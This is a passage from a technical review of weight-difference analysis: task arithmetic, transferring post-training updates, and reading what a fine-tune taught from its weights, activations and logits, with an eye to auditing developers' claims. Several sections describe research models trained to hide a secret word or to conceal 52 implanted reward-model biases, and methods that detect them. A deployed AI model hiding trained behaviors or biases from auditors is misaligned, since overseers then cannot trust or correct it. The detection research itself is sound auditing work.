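Researchers can also keep an update whole and change its strength, add it to another update, or move it to a different base model. The evidence does not show that behavioral updates scale and add smoothly while factual ones do not, so an auditor has no basis for using linearity to tell them apart. How well these operations work depends mainly on how far training moved the weights and in what direction.

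### Task arithmetic

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), by Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues, treats an update as a vector that researchers can scale, add or subtract:

W + αΔW

W + α₁ΔW₁ + α₂ΔW₂

W − αΔW

Adding the updates of several specialized models produced one model that did well on all their tasks. Subtracting an update reduced unwanted behavior, such as generating toxic text.

Let f(W) be something measurable about the model's output, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. If updates had exactly linear effects, then

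f(W + α₁ΔW₁ + α₂ΔW₂) = f(W) + α₁[f(W + ΔW₁) − f(W)] + α₂[f(W + ΔW₂) − f(W)]

Half an update would then produce half the change, and a negated update would produce the opposite change. A Taylor expansion shows why this is plausible for small updates. With all the weights written as one long vector,

f(W + αΔW) ≈ f(W) + α·gᵀΔW + ½α²·ΔWᵀHΔW

Here g is the gradient of f and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. Halving the update halves the first-order term but quarters the second-order term, so the first-order term dominates once the update is small enough. This holds whether fine-tuning taught the model new facts or a polite tone.

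Adding two updates also introduces an interaction term, α₁α₂·ΔW₁ᵀHΔW₂. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) attributes successful addition to updates lying in nearly orthogonal subspaces. But orthogonal updates can still interact, because ΔW₁ᵀHΔW₂ can be nonzero even when ΔW₁ᵀΔW₂ is zero. So the near-zero cosines Altaf found between updates from different data don't guarantee that their effects add.

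Nonlinear terms also contributed to the success of addition in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) replaced CLIP with its first-order expansion around the pretrained weights, accuracy after adding several tasks dropped significantly, although negation worked better.

A small update can still have nonlinear effects. Altaf's random updates ruined a model even though they were the same size as its real post-training update. A random direction has almost no first-order effect on average, so the damage must have come from higher-order terms.

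Grading answers as right or wrong can also make a linear effect look abrupt. Suppose the right answer scores 2 points below the best wrong one, and the full update raises it by 5 points relative to that answer. At strength α the gap is −2 + 5α, so the model's answer switches from wrong to right at α = 0.4, even though the gap changes linearly. A graded rating of politeness would change more gradually. A fair comparison of facts and styles needs the same kind of continuous measure for both.

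### Adding post-training to a new base model

Post-training updates can work on a base model other than the one that produced them. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, subtracted the Llama 3 base model from its chat version and added the difference to the newer Llama 3.1 base:

W_new = W_Llama 3.1 base + (W_Llama 3 chat − W_Llama 3 base)

With 70 billion parameters, the resulting model reached about 95% of the official Llama 3.1 chat model's performance on average, without any further training.

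Cao and colleagues also checked whether test scores can be added the way weights can. They predicted each score by adding the old chat model's gain over its base to the new base model's score. These predictions accounted for over 99% of the variation across more than 500 measurements. The table applies this formula to some of their published results for the 70-billion-parameter models.

| Test | New base | Old chat model | Linear prediction | Measured |
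|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 78.5 | 82.0 | 81.7 | 81.7 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 66.2 | 81.5 | 80.8 | 83.9 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1.3 | 93.3 | 90.2 | 92.3 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 16.2 | 50.0 | 38.7 | 49.8 |
| Tool use (API Bank) | 13.3 | 85.2 | 60.6 | 82.9 |

The high correlation is weaker evidence of linearity than it seems. The old and new base models score about the same on most tests, so the prediction is usually close to the old chat model's score. Where the base models differ, the prediction is inaccurate. Across the 11 benchmarks with all the necessary scores, the prediction was off by 5.8 points on average, compared with 1.2 points for assuming that the new model would match the old chat model. The update appears to bring performance to a certain level rather than add a fixed amount.

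Cao and colleagues then varied the update's strength, α, from 0.5 to 1.5. Most performance curves were flat and slightly concave, peaking near α = 1. Cao and colleagues took the flatness as a sign that the method is robust. The curves also show that scores do not scale linearly with α, even for ordinary post-training, because a linear effect would have kept raising the score beyond α = 1.

Two of their experiments come closer to testing knowledge. In one, they continued pretraining Llama 3.1 on a document about a subject it didn't know, then added the existing post-training update. The official chat models answered none of 60 questions about the document correctly, while the new 8 and 70 billion parameter models each answered 76.7% correctly. A model can therefore retain new facts after a behavioral update is added. The published results don't include the score before the update was added,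 so they don't show whether it made the models lose any facts.

The other experiment used the update from a medical version of Llama 3. Adding it to Llama 3.1 at full strength produced a model that averaged 89.8% on six medical and biology exams, compared with 77.5% for the ordinary Llama 3 chat model. Cao and colleagues also combined half of this update with half of the general Llama 3.1 post-training update, which put the weights exactly halfway between those of the Llama 3.1 chat model and those of Llama 3.1 with the full medical update. If the Llama 3.1 chat model does about as well on these exams as its predecessor, a linear effect would give the mixture an average of 83.6%, compared with the measured 84.1%.

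Instruction following was less linear. The Llama 3.1 chat model scored 71.5% and the full medical version 75.4%, but the mixture scored 82.3%. In this one case, the scores that depend more on knowledge were more linear, contrary to the proposed signature's prediction. However, the medical model may have gained from practice on exam questions as well as from new facts.

### Combining a knowledge update with an instruction update

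Fleshman and Van Durme (2024), in *RE-Adapt*, trained the two updates separately. They obtained an instruction update, Δ, by subtracting a base model from its chat version. They then trained an adapter, Ψ, on the base model with news articles from 2020, using a variant of LoRA, and combined the two:

W_new = W_base + αΨ + βΔ

They usually set both strengths to 0.5. The table shows the percentage of responses from Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters that contained the exact reference answer. The second column covers questions about the news articles, and the third covers unrelated general questions.

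| Model | News | General |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 3 |
| Base with the news adapter | 3 | 4 |
| Chat model | 19 | 34 |
| Chat model trained on the news | 22 | 22 |
| Both updates at half strength | 27 | 34 |

Training the chat model directly on news articles made it worse at general questions, while combining the updates did not. On news questions, combining the updates had a smaller advantage with other models. It scored 22% with Mistral, compared with 21% for direct training, and both methods scored 18% with Gemma.

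The effects of the two updates were far from additive. The news adapter raised the base model's score on news questions by 3 points and the instruction update raised it by 19. If the effects were additive, half of each update would have produced a score of about 11%, but the measured score was 27%. The base model probably learned facts from the articles through the adapter but was poor at answering questions until the instruction update improved that skill. A researcher who tested only the adapter would have greatly underestimated what it taught.

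Fleshman and Van Durme also weakened the instruction update of Llama 3 without adding any new knowledge, and accuracy on general questions improved. They concluded that instruction tuning had degraded some pretrained knowledge and that weakening the update restored it. This resembles the gain that Ye and colleagues found when they undid part of a harmful update. Changes in answer style could also have contributed, because a response counted as correct if it contained the reference answer, regardless of any extra text. With both updates at half strength, a score that credited partial matches rose from 46 to 52 on general questions, but the share of exact matches stayed at 34%.

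### A weaker update can help one test and hurt another

Altaf applied the same kind of scaling to Qwen3-0.6B as a control for edits that weaken only selected singular directions. Multiplying the whole post-training update by about 0.75 shrank it by as much as halving its weaker directions did.

| Change to the update | GSM8K, one attempt | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | – |
| Weak directions × 0.2, cutoff from effective rank | 62.3% | 0.0 |
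| Weak directions × 0.5, cutoff from stable rank | 62.9% | +0.6 |
| Whole update × 0.75 | 65.8% | +3.4 |

Scaling every direction equally worked better than choosing directions by rank. It also raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer in eight attempts by 2.7 points. Accuracy at strength 0.75 was higher than that of both the chat model and the base model, which scored 59.5% with its own prompt, so accuracy did not change linearly with strength.

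The benefit did not extend to the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, where average accuracy fell from 25.9% to 22.9%, although the uncertainty range included zero change. The share of questions with at least one correct answer in four attempts rose by 7.5 points, so the answers became more varied without being right more often. The best strength for an update therefore depends on the test as well as the training, which makes it a poor sign of what the model learned.

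### How far scaling works

The widest comparison of training types is in *Task Vector Descent*, by Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues (2026). They trained models on a series of tasks or types of text, and after each one kept only a fraction λ of the update before moving to the next. They looked for the fraction that gave the best average performance across all tasks.

In continued pretraining on ten types of text, keeping 60% of each update worked best when the model saw 512 batches of one type in a row. The best fraction was also 60% for GRPO on reasoning puzzles. For SFT on the same puzzles, keeping 40% of each update after 32 batches raised the average gain from 30 to 42 points. For six users' style preferences, the best fraction was 20% or 40%, depending on the length of training. These values don't separate knowledge from behavior, since continued pretraining and GRPO share the same best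 value. They also depend on how much each update damaged performance on other tasks, so they don't measure linearity directly.

Baumann and colleagues found a much clearer difference between moderate and very long training. They averaged the weights of SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct with those of checkpoints from a long SFT run on mathematics, in varying proportions, and the averaged models showed no sharp loss of accuracy. They then did the same with Qwen2.5 base models and their programming specialists, Qwen2.5-Coder. At 7 billion parameters, the base model scored 63.4% on a programming test and the Coder model scored 68.8%. A mix of 60% base weights and 40% Coder weights scored 18.2%, far below the 65.6% expected if accuracy changed linearly with the proportions.

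The updates of the two smaller Qwen2.5-Coder models that Altaf measured were nearly as large as the original weights, so the failure may be due to update size and doesn't show that programming knowledge scales badly. Updates from shorter continued pretraining worked well at partial strength in Baumann and colleagues' own experiments. DARE's failure on Code Llama's large update is also consistent with size being the cause.

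### Straight paths in reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues found that most weights follow straight paths during RL, which is different from weight changes having linear effects. They tested whether the paths were straight only because the updates were small. Weights that changed by more than 5% still had an average R² above 0.7, as did weights in a run with a learning rate of 0.00001, ten times the usual value. Replacing the Adam optimizer with a simpler one also made no difference.

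Adding noise to the training signal made SFT paths straighter, raising the median R² from 0.43 to as much as 0.58, though too much noise lowered it again. This supports Wang and colleagues' view that RL paths are straight because the reward is noisy. They found similarly straight paths in RL on mathematics and on instruction following, so straightness does not show what the model was trained on.

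They also found that the model's log-probabilities changed almost linearly during RL, which is less obvious. If a layer's weights and input both change steadily with training step t, its output is

(W₀ + tΔW)(x₀ + tΔx) = W₀x₀ + t(ΔW·x₀ + W₀Δx) + t²ΔW·Δx

In the layer they examined, the t² term was negligible. Most of the change came from W₀Δx, the effect of small adjustments in earlier layers.

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, made a stronger claim about rank. They kept only the strongest singular direction of each RL update and scaled it up to the size of the full update. They reported that these reduced models recovered over 99% of the reasoning gains, but they measured this by dividing the reduced model's accuracy by the full model's. If RL raised accuracy from 60% to 80%, a reduced model with 79.2% accuracy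 would score 99% on this measure but keep 96% of the gain.

SFT and distillation (training on another model's outputs) needed many more directions than RL, and their updates were 10 to 100 times larger. The comparison also used reasoning tests. It therefore can't show whether the difference came from the method, the size of the update or the kind of material learned.

*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* uses "rank-1" in another sense, to describe fitting a matrix's path through training with a single direction. That direction can itself have full rank when written as a matrix. For most matrices, a straight line fitted the position along this direction with an R² above 0.98. This result needs a noise baseline too. If every training step were random and of equal average size, the strongest direction of a long path would hold about 81% of the path's energy. The position along it would follow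 a quarter of a sine wave, which a straight line fits with an R² of 0.96.

Prediction is better evidence of a consistent direction, since the next steps of a random walk are unpredictable. From the first 75 of 500 training steps, the method predicted weights for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B that scored 71.6% on MATH, compared with 71.5% after the full training. But extending the same line too far eventually made some models much worse. For Qwen3-8B-Base, a prediction from the first 50 steps scored 86.2% when extended to step 400, 57.4% at step 750 and 22.7% at step 1,000, compared with 73.9% for the base model before this training. Performance can therefore change very nonlinearly even when the weights move in a straight line. The experiments covered only Qwen models trained on mathematics.

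### Do facts scale differently from styles?

None of these studies trained a base model on a known list of facts and, separately, on a style, then compared how the two updates scale or add. The medical experiment comes closest, but its exam scores reflect both knowledge and practice at answering. A direct test would need updates of similar size and the same continuous measure for both, such as the log-probabilities of the new answers and of text in the new style. It would also need to test each update with and without an instruction update, since RE-Adapt showed that a base model's answers can fail to show most of what an adapter learned.

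Until someone runs that test, linearity can't show whether a stage taught knowledge or behavior. If an update fails at partial strength, an auditor should first suspect very long training. If it scales smoothly, it probably stayed within a region where the model's outputs change gradually, but it could still have taught thousands of facts.

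## Reading what an update contains from weights, activations and outputs

Measuring an update's size, rank and location reduces it to a few numbers. Other methods try to recover what the training was about, sometimes as a description in words. Some of them need only the weights, while others run the original and fine-tuned models on text and compare their activations (the vectors inside the network) or outputs. So far, these methods have recovered the topic of training far more often than specific facts, and they have recovered more from activations and outputs than from weights.

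### Why direction carries content

With strengths σ, output directions u and input directions v, the singular value decomposition of an update is

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

For an input x, the matrix's output therefore changes by

ΔW·x = σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·x)u₂ + …

The input directions determine which inputs the update responds to, and the output directions determine what it adds. If an input is at right angles to every input direction, the update has no effect on it. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) uses these directions to look for hidden content in adapters for image generators.

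An update's norm, stable rank and effective rank are computed from the strengths alone, without u and v. In the associative-memory algebra, teaching a model that Bergadena is in Portugal instead of Greece would change the output direction but could leave the strength and rank the same. Training the model to open every answer politely could also add a rank-one term of the same strength.

Most of the numbers in an update describe directions. A rank-one update to an 896 × 896 matrix has 1,791 independent numbers. One is the singular value, and the other 1,790 specify the two directions. This is why Altaf could ruin a model by randomizing the directions of its real update while keeping the singular values.

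But a direction has meaning only within a particular model. One way to interpret it is to pass it through the model's output matrix and list the words whose scores it raises most. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) tried this on adapters for ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. For every adapter, most of the game's command words ranked first in at least one layer and direction, so a high rank could not show what a particular adapter had learned. Using only the strongest direction in each matrix still gives 112 ranked lists (28 layers, two matrices per layer and two signs), and a search through that many will turn up many words by chance.

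The same study removed parts of an adapter that had learned to win games and follow an added rule. With only the adapter's MLP changes, the model won 92% of 60 games and followed the rule in 92%. With only its attention changes, the model won 77% but followed the rule in 7%. A behavior can therefore depend mainly on the MLP matrices, so finding most of an update's effect there does not indicate that the update added facts.

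### Predicting an adapter's properties from its weights

A classifier can learn what directions mean from labeled examples. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) builds one that needs only the adapter file, without running the language model. The main obstacle is that many pairs of LoRA matrices give the same update. For any invertible matrix G, the pair BG and G⁻¹A has the same product as B and A, so two adapters can look unrelated but have exactly the same effect.

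W2T removes this ambiguity by computing the singular value decomposition of the product BA. It turns each u, v and σ into a token, and a small transformer combines the tokens, first within each matrix and then across matrices, into a vector that represents the whole adapter. A simple predictor then estimates a label from that vector. When Han and colleagues fed in the raw LoRA matrices instead, performance fell sharply.

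They tested W2T on rank-8 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B that changed only the query and value matrices:

- **Emotions.** Each of 20,000 adapters was the product of training on a single short text, and W2T had to predict which of 28 emotions the text expressed. On average, it gave an adapter with a given emotion a higher score than one without it 61% of the time, where chance is 50%.
- **Accuracy.** For 10,000 adapters trained on the same science questions with different settings, W2T predicted test accuracy to within 0.32 percentage points on average.
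- **Task.** Given an adapter trained on a few examples of one of four tasks, W2T had to find other adapters for the same task. Its closest match was right 38% of the time for adapters trained on one example and 71% for those trained on 256. Chance is about 25%.

The accuracy result is the most impressive but the least informative about an update's content, because all those adapters learned from the same data. They differed in learning rate, length of training and similar settings, which also affect the size of an update. On the task test, W2T ranked adapters for school mathematics no better than chance, although it did well on two of the other three tasks.

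W2T worked much better on adapters for an image generator, each trained on pictures of one celebrity. It ranked these adapters correctly by attributes such as gray hair about 90% of the time. Han and colleagues did not test whether W2T could recover new facts or distinguish them from behaviors. An auditor would also need to train W2T on thousands of labeled adapters made from the same base model or a very similar one.

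### Training a model to describe an update

A language model can also learn to describe an update in words. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe how the fine-tuning changed it, and demonstrated it on hidden behaviors and newly learned knowledge. In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) object that such methods work only in narrow domains and readily produce made-up descriptions of updates that contain no information.

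Their own method requires the update and the model it came from, Qwen3-14B. It trains a second copy of that model, the Reader, in four steps:

1. Fine-tune a temporary copy of Qwen3-14B on eight examples of one fact or one behavior, and keep the LoRA update.
2. Add this update to the Reader's weights and freeze it.
3. Give the Reader a prompt with no hint about the topic, such as "summarize the knowledge change you just experienced".
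4. Train the Reader's own weights to produce a sentence that states the fact or behavior, then remove the update.

The Reader can use the update because both copies started from the same weights, so a direction has a similar meaning in each. Chen, Lin and Shao trained the Reader on 8,592 facts and 8,592 behaviors. They kept only facts that the original model could answer questions about after fine-tuning but not before. They used a fixed pseudorandom rule to set each adapter's rank, from 16 to 256, so that the rank gave no clue to the content.

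They then tested the Reader on 100 new updates of each kind, with 100 attempts per update. At least one attempt was correct for 2% of the facts and 16% of the behaviors. This measure is lenient because an update the Reader describes correctly in only 1% of attempts still has a 63% chance of getting at least one correct attempt. An auditor with 100 different descriptions would not know which one was correct.

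The gap between 2% and 16% is unlikely to be due to chance, but it does not prove that weights record behaviors more clearly than facts. To pass, a description of a fact had to include its subject, the relation, the value and every necessary qualifier, and many of the facts came from difficult science and mathematics tests. A general habit, such as checking intermediate results, is easier to guess. Chen, Lin and Shao did not repeat the 100 attempts with the wrong update or no update, so guessing could account for some of the successes.

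To discourage invented descriptions, the researchers used an update of zero in an eighth of the training episodes and random numbers in another eighth. In both cases, the Reader was trained to output that nothing new was present. The training loss on these controls fell quickly, but the researchers did not report how often the finished Reader gave the right answer for new empty or random updates. Even a perfect score would not show that the Reader declines to answer when it can't read a real update. Random numbers lack the few strong directions that training produces, so the Reader could detect them without decoding any content.

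Another control gives better evidence that the Reader uses an update's content. It compared the Reader's loss on correct descriptions of 200 new facts and behaviors when the Reader was given the matching update, another update of the same kind, or no update. Compared with no update, the matching update lowered the loss by 0.223 nats per token, and the wrong one lowered it by 0.097. So over 40% of the improvement came from having any real update of that kind. The remaining 0.126 nats means the matching update made each token of the correct description about 13% more probable, on average, than the wrong one did.

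This test doesn't measure whether the Reader can tell a fact from a behavior, because the wrong update was always of the same kind as the right one. Each update also contained only one item, while an ordinary training stage may contain thousands.

The Reader seems to encode more about particular weights than it can state in its reports. Chen, Lin and Shao computed which weights would most affect the Reader's probability of reporting that it had learned to refuse harmful requests. When they used this to choose 0.5% of the rows in the original model's matrices and set them to zero, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 57.9% to 64.1%. Choosing rows for the opposite report lowered refusals to 55.4%. Gradients from the original model did not separate the two goals. The researchers did not try this approach on facts.

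### Activations on unrelated text

Fine-tuning on one narrow topic can change a model's activations even on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) used these changes to identify what a model had learned. Its method, the Activation Difference Lens, needs the activations of both the original and fine-tuned models but not the training data.

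They ran both models on 10,000 samples of web text and subtracted the base model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's. They averaged the difference separately for each of the first five tokens, then interpreted each average in two ways. First, they converted it into a list of related words. Second, they added a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while that model answered ordinary prompts, a method called steering. Steering exaggerates whatever the training added, and the steered answers resembled the training data.

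The researchers gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to describe the purpose of the training. Another model graded the description from 1 to 5. The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Of these, 20 had learned false facts through training on synthetic documents, the method Slocum and colleagues used to implant beliefs with low-rank adapters. The other 13 had learned behaviors, such as giving harmful advice, preferring cats or hiding a secret word in a guessing game.

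| Agent's information | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Activation results and 5 test prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation results only | 82% | 24% |
| No activation results, 50 test prompts | 39% | 1% |

For a false-fact model, a grade of 2 required only the general topic, such as cake baking, and higher grades required specific claims, such as baking at 450 degrees. For one cake model, the agent correctly described training in technical cooking instruction with an emphasis on scientific terms, and received a 3. The agent therefore identified topics well but individual facts much less often. One of the clearest results was for a behavior, a preference for cats that a model had acquired by training on lists of numbers. That model produced words such as "cat" and "kitty", although its training data never mentioned cats.

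Minder and colleagues suggest that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by making baking words more likely everywhere. To test this, they took the part of each fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the average difference and replaced it with the base model's values. The models became worse at predicting their training documents, and two of the three also became better at predicting ordinary text.

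The algebra for facts and dispositions helps explain why topics are easier to recover. A term that responds to one subject has little effect on random web text, because v·x is small for most inputs, while a shift that applies to every input remains after averaging. This shared shift reveals the topic when the training data are false facts about cakes. It might reveal only the document format if the data were thousands of account numbers with no common theme, but the researchers did not test such a set.

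### When ordinary text hides the trace

The traces weakened when Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into the training data. They kept 40,000 documents about false facts and added up to 80,000 web documents. Adding even 4,000 substantially reduced the traces. With 40,000 of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2.

The added text also made one small Llama model learn the false facts less well, so the weaker trace could partly reflect weaker learning. This effect on learning was considerably smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models. Slocum and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter models also learned false beliefs from an equal mixture, so a model can learn a false fact at a ratio that hid the trace in smaller models.

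Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left few or no readable traces, but narrow training done after it was still detectable. The agent identified the false-fact topics about as well when the researchers subtracted the activations of the original pretrained model instead of those of the chat model. An auditor without the intermediate chat checkpoint could therefore find a narrow final stage of training, although failing to find one would not rule out new facts.

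### Comparing SFT and RL with a crosscoder

An average difference can hide changes that affect only some inputs. A crosscoder separates activations into many features, each of which is a pattern that is active on only a small share of tokens. It is a small network that takes in the activations of two or more models, describes them with one shared list of features, and uses that list to reconstruct each model's activations. Each feature has a separate output vector for every model. If d_base and d_tuned are a feature's vectors for two models, its specificity to the fine-tuned model is

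‖d_tuned‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_tuned‖)

A value of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, and a value near 1 means almost only the fine-tuned model uses it.

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematics data, separately with SFT and with RL. Most features were near 0.5 in every comparison, but SFT produced many features above 0.8 and RL produced few. The 50 features most specific to the SFT model appeared early and largely persisted, while the 50 most specific to the RL model kept changing until late in training.

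These differences don't show that SFT added more knowledge. SFT trained the model to imitate complete solutions from a teacher model, so the new features could represent the teacher's style, its methods or the content of the problems. Like the earlier comparisons of SFT and RL, the experiment didn't include a set of new facts. Crosscoders can also make shared features look specific to one model unless researchers correct for the method's bias toward sparse descriptions.

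Shi and colleagues also tried to show that the base models already had the knowledge behind RL's improvements. Using science and common-sense questions that only the RL model in each pair answered correctly, they found 50 features in one pair and 16 in the other that were consistently more active after RL. Strengthening these features in the base models corrected 12.5% to 56% of the wrong answers.

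This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it appears. Most of these tests offer four options, so a model that replaced a wrong answer with another option at random would be right a third of the time. Four of the five gains for the smaller model were between 33% and 38%. The 56% gain, for the larger model on science questions, is harder to explain by guessing and suggests that RL made existing knowledge easier to use.

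### Comparing a change with run-to-run noise

Training the same model twice on the same data gives two different sets of activations, so a difference from the base model may partly reflect chance. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured how much in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*. They used an existing dictionary of features for Qwen3-1.7B and recorded which layer 14 features were active together with which layer 22 features on 500 ordinary texts. For each model, they listed the 10,000 strongest pairs. The distance between two models is the fraction of distinct pairs across both lists that appear in only one list.

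| Training | Distance from the base model | Distance between repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.057–0.061 | 0.034–0.038 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.032–0.036 | 0.030–0.033 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.034–0.039 | 0.035–0.039 |

Every SFT run was further from the base model than any two SFT runs were from each other, and the same was true in Llama-3.1-8B. But chance variation between runs could account for more than half of the distance from the base. DPO's distance from the base was at the edge of its range of chance variation, and GRPO's was within its own.

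The GRPO models had nevertheless become better at their task of calling software functions, so a model can gain a skill without a detectable shift in this measure. The larger shift after SFT may simply be due to its learning rate, which was ten times higher than DPO's.

The SFT signature is weak evidence of what an update contains. Chen, Le and colleagues could detect it equally well after replacing the dictionary with random directions, which have no interpretable meaning. Much of the lost connection strength was in connections to a single feature that responds to numbers, spaces and markup. They also note that all 900 training examples were about function calls, so the signature could be the same kind of narrow-data trace that Minder and colleagues found.

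Their controls also showed that a few features accounted for a very large share of the connections in both the GRPO models and the base model, so this concentration is not a signature of RL. Repeating the analysis of one model on a different type of graphics processor changed the result by about as much as retraining the model.

### Ranking words by how much their scores rise

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) needs only the logits, which are the scores each model gives to every possible next token. It runs the base and fine-tuned models on the same ordinary text and subtracts the base model's scores from the fine-tuned model's. At each position, it lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most. It then counts how often each token appears in these lists and takes the 100 most frequent.

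The recommended settings use 30 positions in each of 1,000 texts, so a token can appear up to 30,000 times. With random lists and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, each token would appear about 20 times. A word such as "cake" that appears thousands of times in the lists for unrelated text is therefore a strong clue.

Such a word may never appear in the model's answers. A score increase of 4.6 relative to the other tokens makes a word about 100 times more likely, but if its original probability was one in a billion, the new one is still one in ten million. Comparing scores detects this change, which reading sampled answers would miss.

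Kocher and colleagues tested Diff Mining on the false-fact models whose training data also included ordinary text. Diff Mining found more relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens at every ratio, up to two ordinary documents for each false-fact document, and agents that used its results received higher grades. Mixing in ordinary text therefore hides a topic from the Activation Difference Lens but leaves traces that Diff Mining can detect.

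Another version of Diff Mining groups words that tend to rise together. For a model that had learned false facts about both cakes and code comments, one group contained baking words and another mostly programming words. A third contained fragments of words in capital letters from headings in the synthetic documents. This group reflects the documents' format, but an auditor could mistake it for a separate subject.

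The hardest test was a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 hidden biases. Its developers had trained it on false claims about what reward models prefer, then trained it to conceal the biases. Diff Mining found words related to at least a third of the biases. For example, "chocolate" matched the claim that reward models favor recipes with chocolate. On Spanish and multilingual text, Diff Mining found color words, which matched a bias about answers in Spanish. The choice of text therefore affects what the method can find.

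Kocher and colleagues matched these words to a list of biases they already had, but an auditor who saw only "chocolate", "math" and "population" would still have to work out the claims. The words also don't show whether the model believes something about chocolate, adds it to recipes, or both.

### Weights, activations and outputs on the same models

*Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (Rane, 2026) compared evidence from weights, activations and outputs on 36 adapters for Qwen3.5-0.8B. The adapters were trained on 18 datasets in five domains: medicine, code, mathematics, languages other than English, and stories. All had rank 16, and all but one were trained on 1.5 million tokens, so the amount of training could not reveal the domain.

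Rane calculated 48 statistics from the weights, including norms, the largest singular values and each layer's share of the total. Rane also ran the fine-tuned models on 200 neutral prompts, such as "Describe your morning routine", and recorded the size and spread of the activations in each layer. For outputs, Rane mainly used the meaning of the generated answers. Rane then tested whether a simple classifier could identify the domain of an adapter from a dataset the classifier had never seen.

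| Evidence | Correct domain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics | 42% | 19–64% |
| Activations | 61% | 42–81% |
| Outputs | 64% | 42–86% |

Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The intervals account for the two adapters from each dataset being related, and they are wide enough that the weight result could be due to chance, so the order of the three methods is only suggestive. The generated text alone, without token probabilities, gave the same 64%.

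Rane thinks the weight statistics probably did poorly because they discard singular directions. Most of the activation measurements also recorded only sizes, but those sizes depend on the update's directions, because the update's effect on each layer depends on how well its input directions match the prompts. Two updates with identical singular values can therefore produce activations of different sizes.

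Changing the adapter rank also caused errors in the weight classifier. When Rane trained rank-64 adapters on five datasets, one from each domain, the classifier labeled all five as medical. Changing the rank to 8 or 64 did not change any of the predictions made from outputs.

The same weight statistics did distinguish individual datasets. If the classifier had been trained on another adapter from the same dataset, it always picked the correct dataset out of the 18, even when the two adapters used different samples of the data. An auditor who suspected a particular dataset could train a similar adapter on it and compare the two, but would need to match the training settings closely.

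Better use of directions might improve the results from weights. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that existing studies don't allow a fair comparison. One method that uses the strongest singular directions was tested on detecting individual inputs that trigger hidden behavior, while the Activation Difference Lens was graded on its descriptions of whole models. In one test on LoRA adapters, *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) also found outputs far more revealing than a summary of the weights. Rane's five domains differ in subject, vocabulary and format at once, so recognizing a medical adapter doesn't show whether it learned new medical facts or only learned to write like a doctor.

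## Using weight signatures in an audit

Suppose a developer says that a training stage changed only a model's tone or safety behavior, and an auditor with the checkpoints from before and after wants to test that claim. Comparing the weights can show that the developer named the wrong base model or understated the amount of training. It can also help the auditor choose what to ask the model, but it can't confirm that the stage added no facts.

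### Who has both checkpoints

Anyone can compute an open-weight model's update if the developer has also published the checkpoint from before the fine-tuning stage. It is often unclear which checkpoint that is. *modelDNA* (2026) reports that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, have no documented parent, and that the site does not verify the parents that uploaders name.

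For a closed model, only the developer and people it gives access to can compare the weights, unless a court intervenes. In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe how a trusted authority could obtain a suspect model's weights through a legal complaint. A company that pays a contractor to fine-tune its own model can compare the weights because it already has the base model and receives the fine-tuned one.

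People who can only query a model have to rely on its outputs. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) considers how they could work out which models descend from which, but assumes they know a set of tasks that covers all the fine-tuning.

### A medical specialist

*Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026), from Oracle Health AI and two universities, examines two models trained to specialize in medicine. MedGemma-4B scored 58.2% on 1,810 multiple-choice medical questions, compared with 49.8% for the general Gemma 3 model it came from. HuatuoGPT-o1-7B gained 4.5 points over Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

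The MedGemma update changed every type of attention and MLP matrix by 24–37% of its original size, while none of the seven chat updates that Altaf measured exceeded 13%. The MLP matrices held 65% of the update's energy but contain 83% of the weights, so a typical attention weight moved about 1.6 times as far as a typical MLP weight. In HuatuoGPT-o1, the MLP matrices held 88% of the energy and 87% of the weights, so a typical attention weight moved about as far as a typical MLP weight.

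The researchers then added parts of each update to the base model and measured how much of the specialist's gain appeared. As controls, they added randomly selected matrices from the same update, matched to the MLP matrices by number of weights or by energy, and averaged the results over ten selections of each kind.

| Part of the update added | Share of gain, MedGemma | Share of gain, HuatuoGPT-o1 |
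|---|---|---|
| All attention and MLP matrices | 97% | 118% |
| MLP matrices | 70% | 102% |
| Random matrices, same number of weights | 81% | 112% |
| Random matrices, same energy | 56% | 110% |
| Attention matrices | 36% | 34% |

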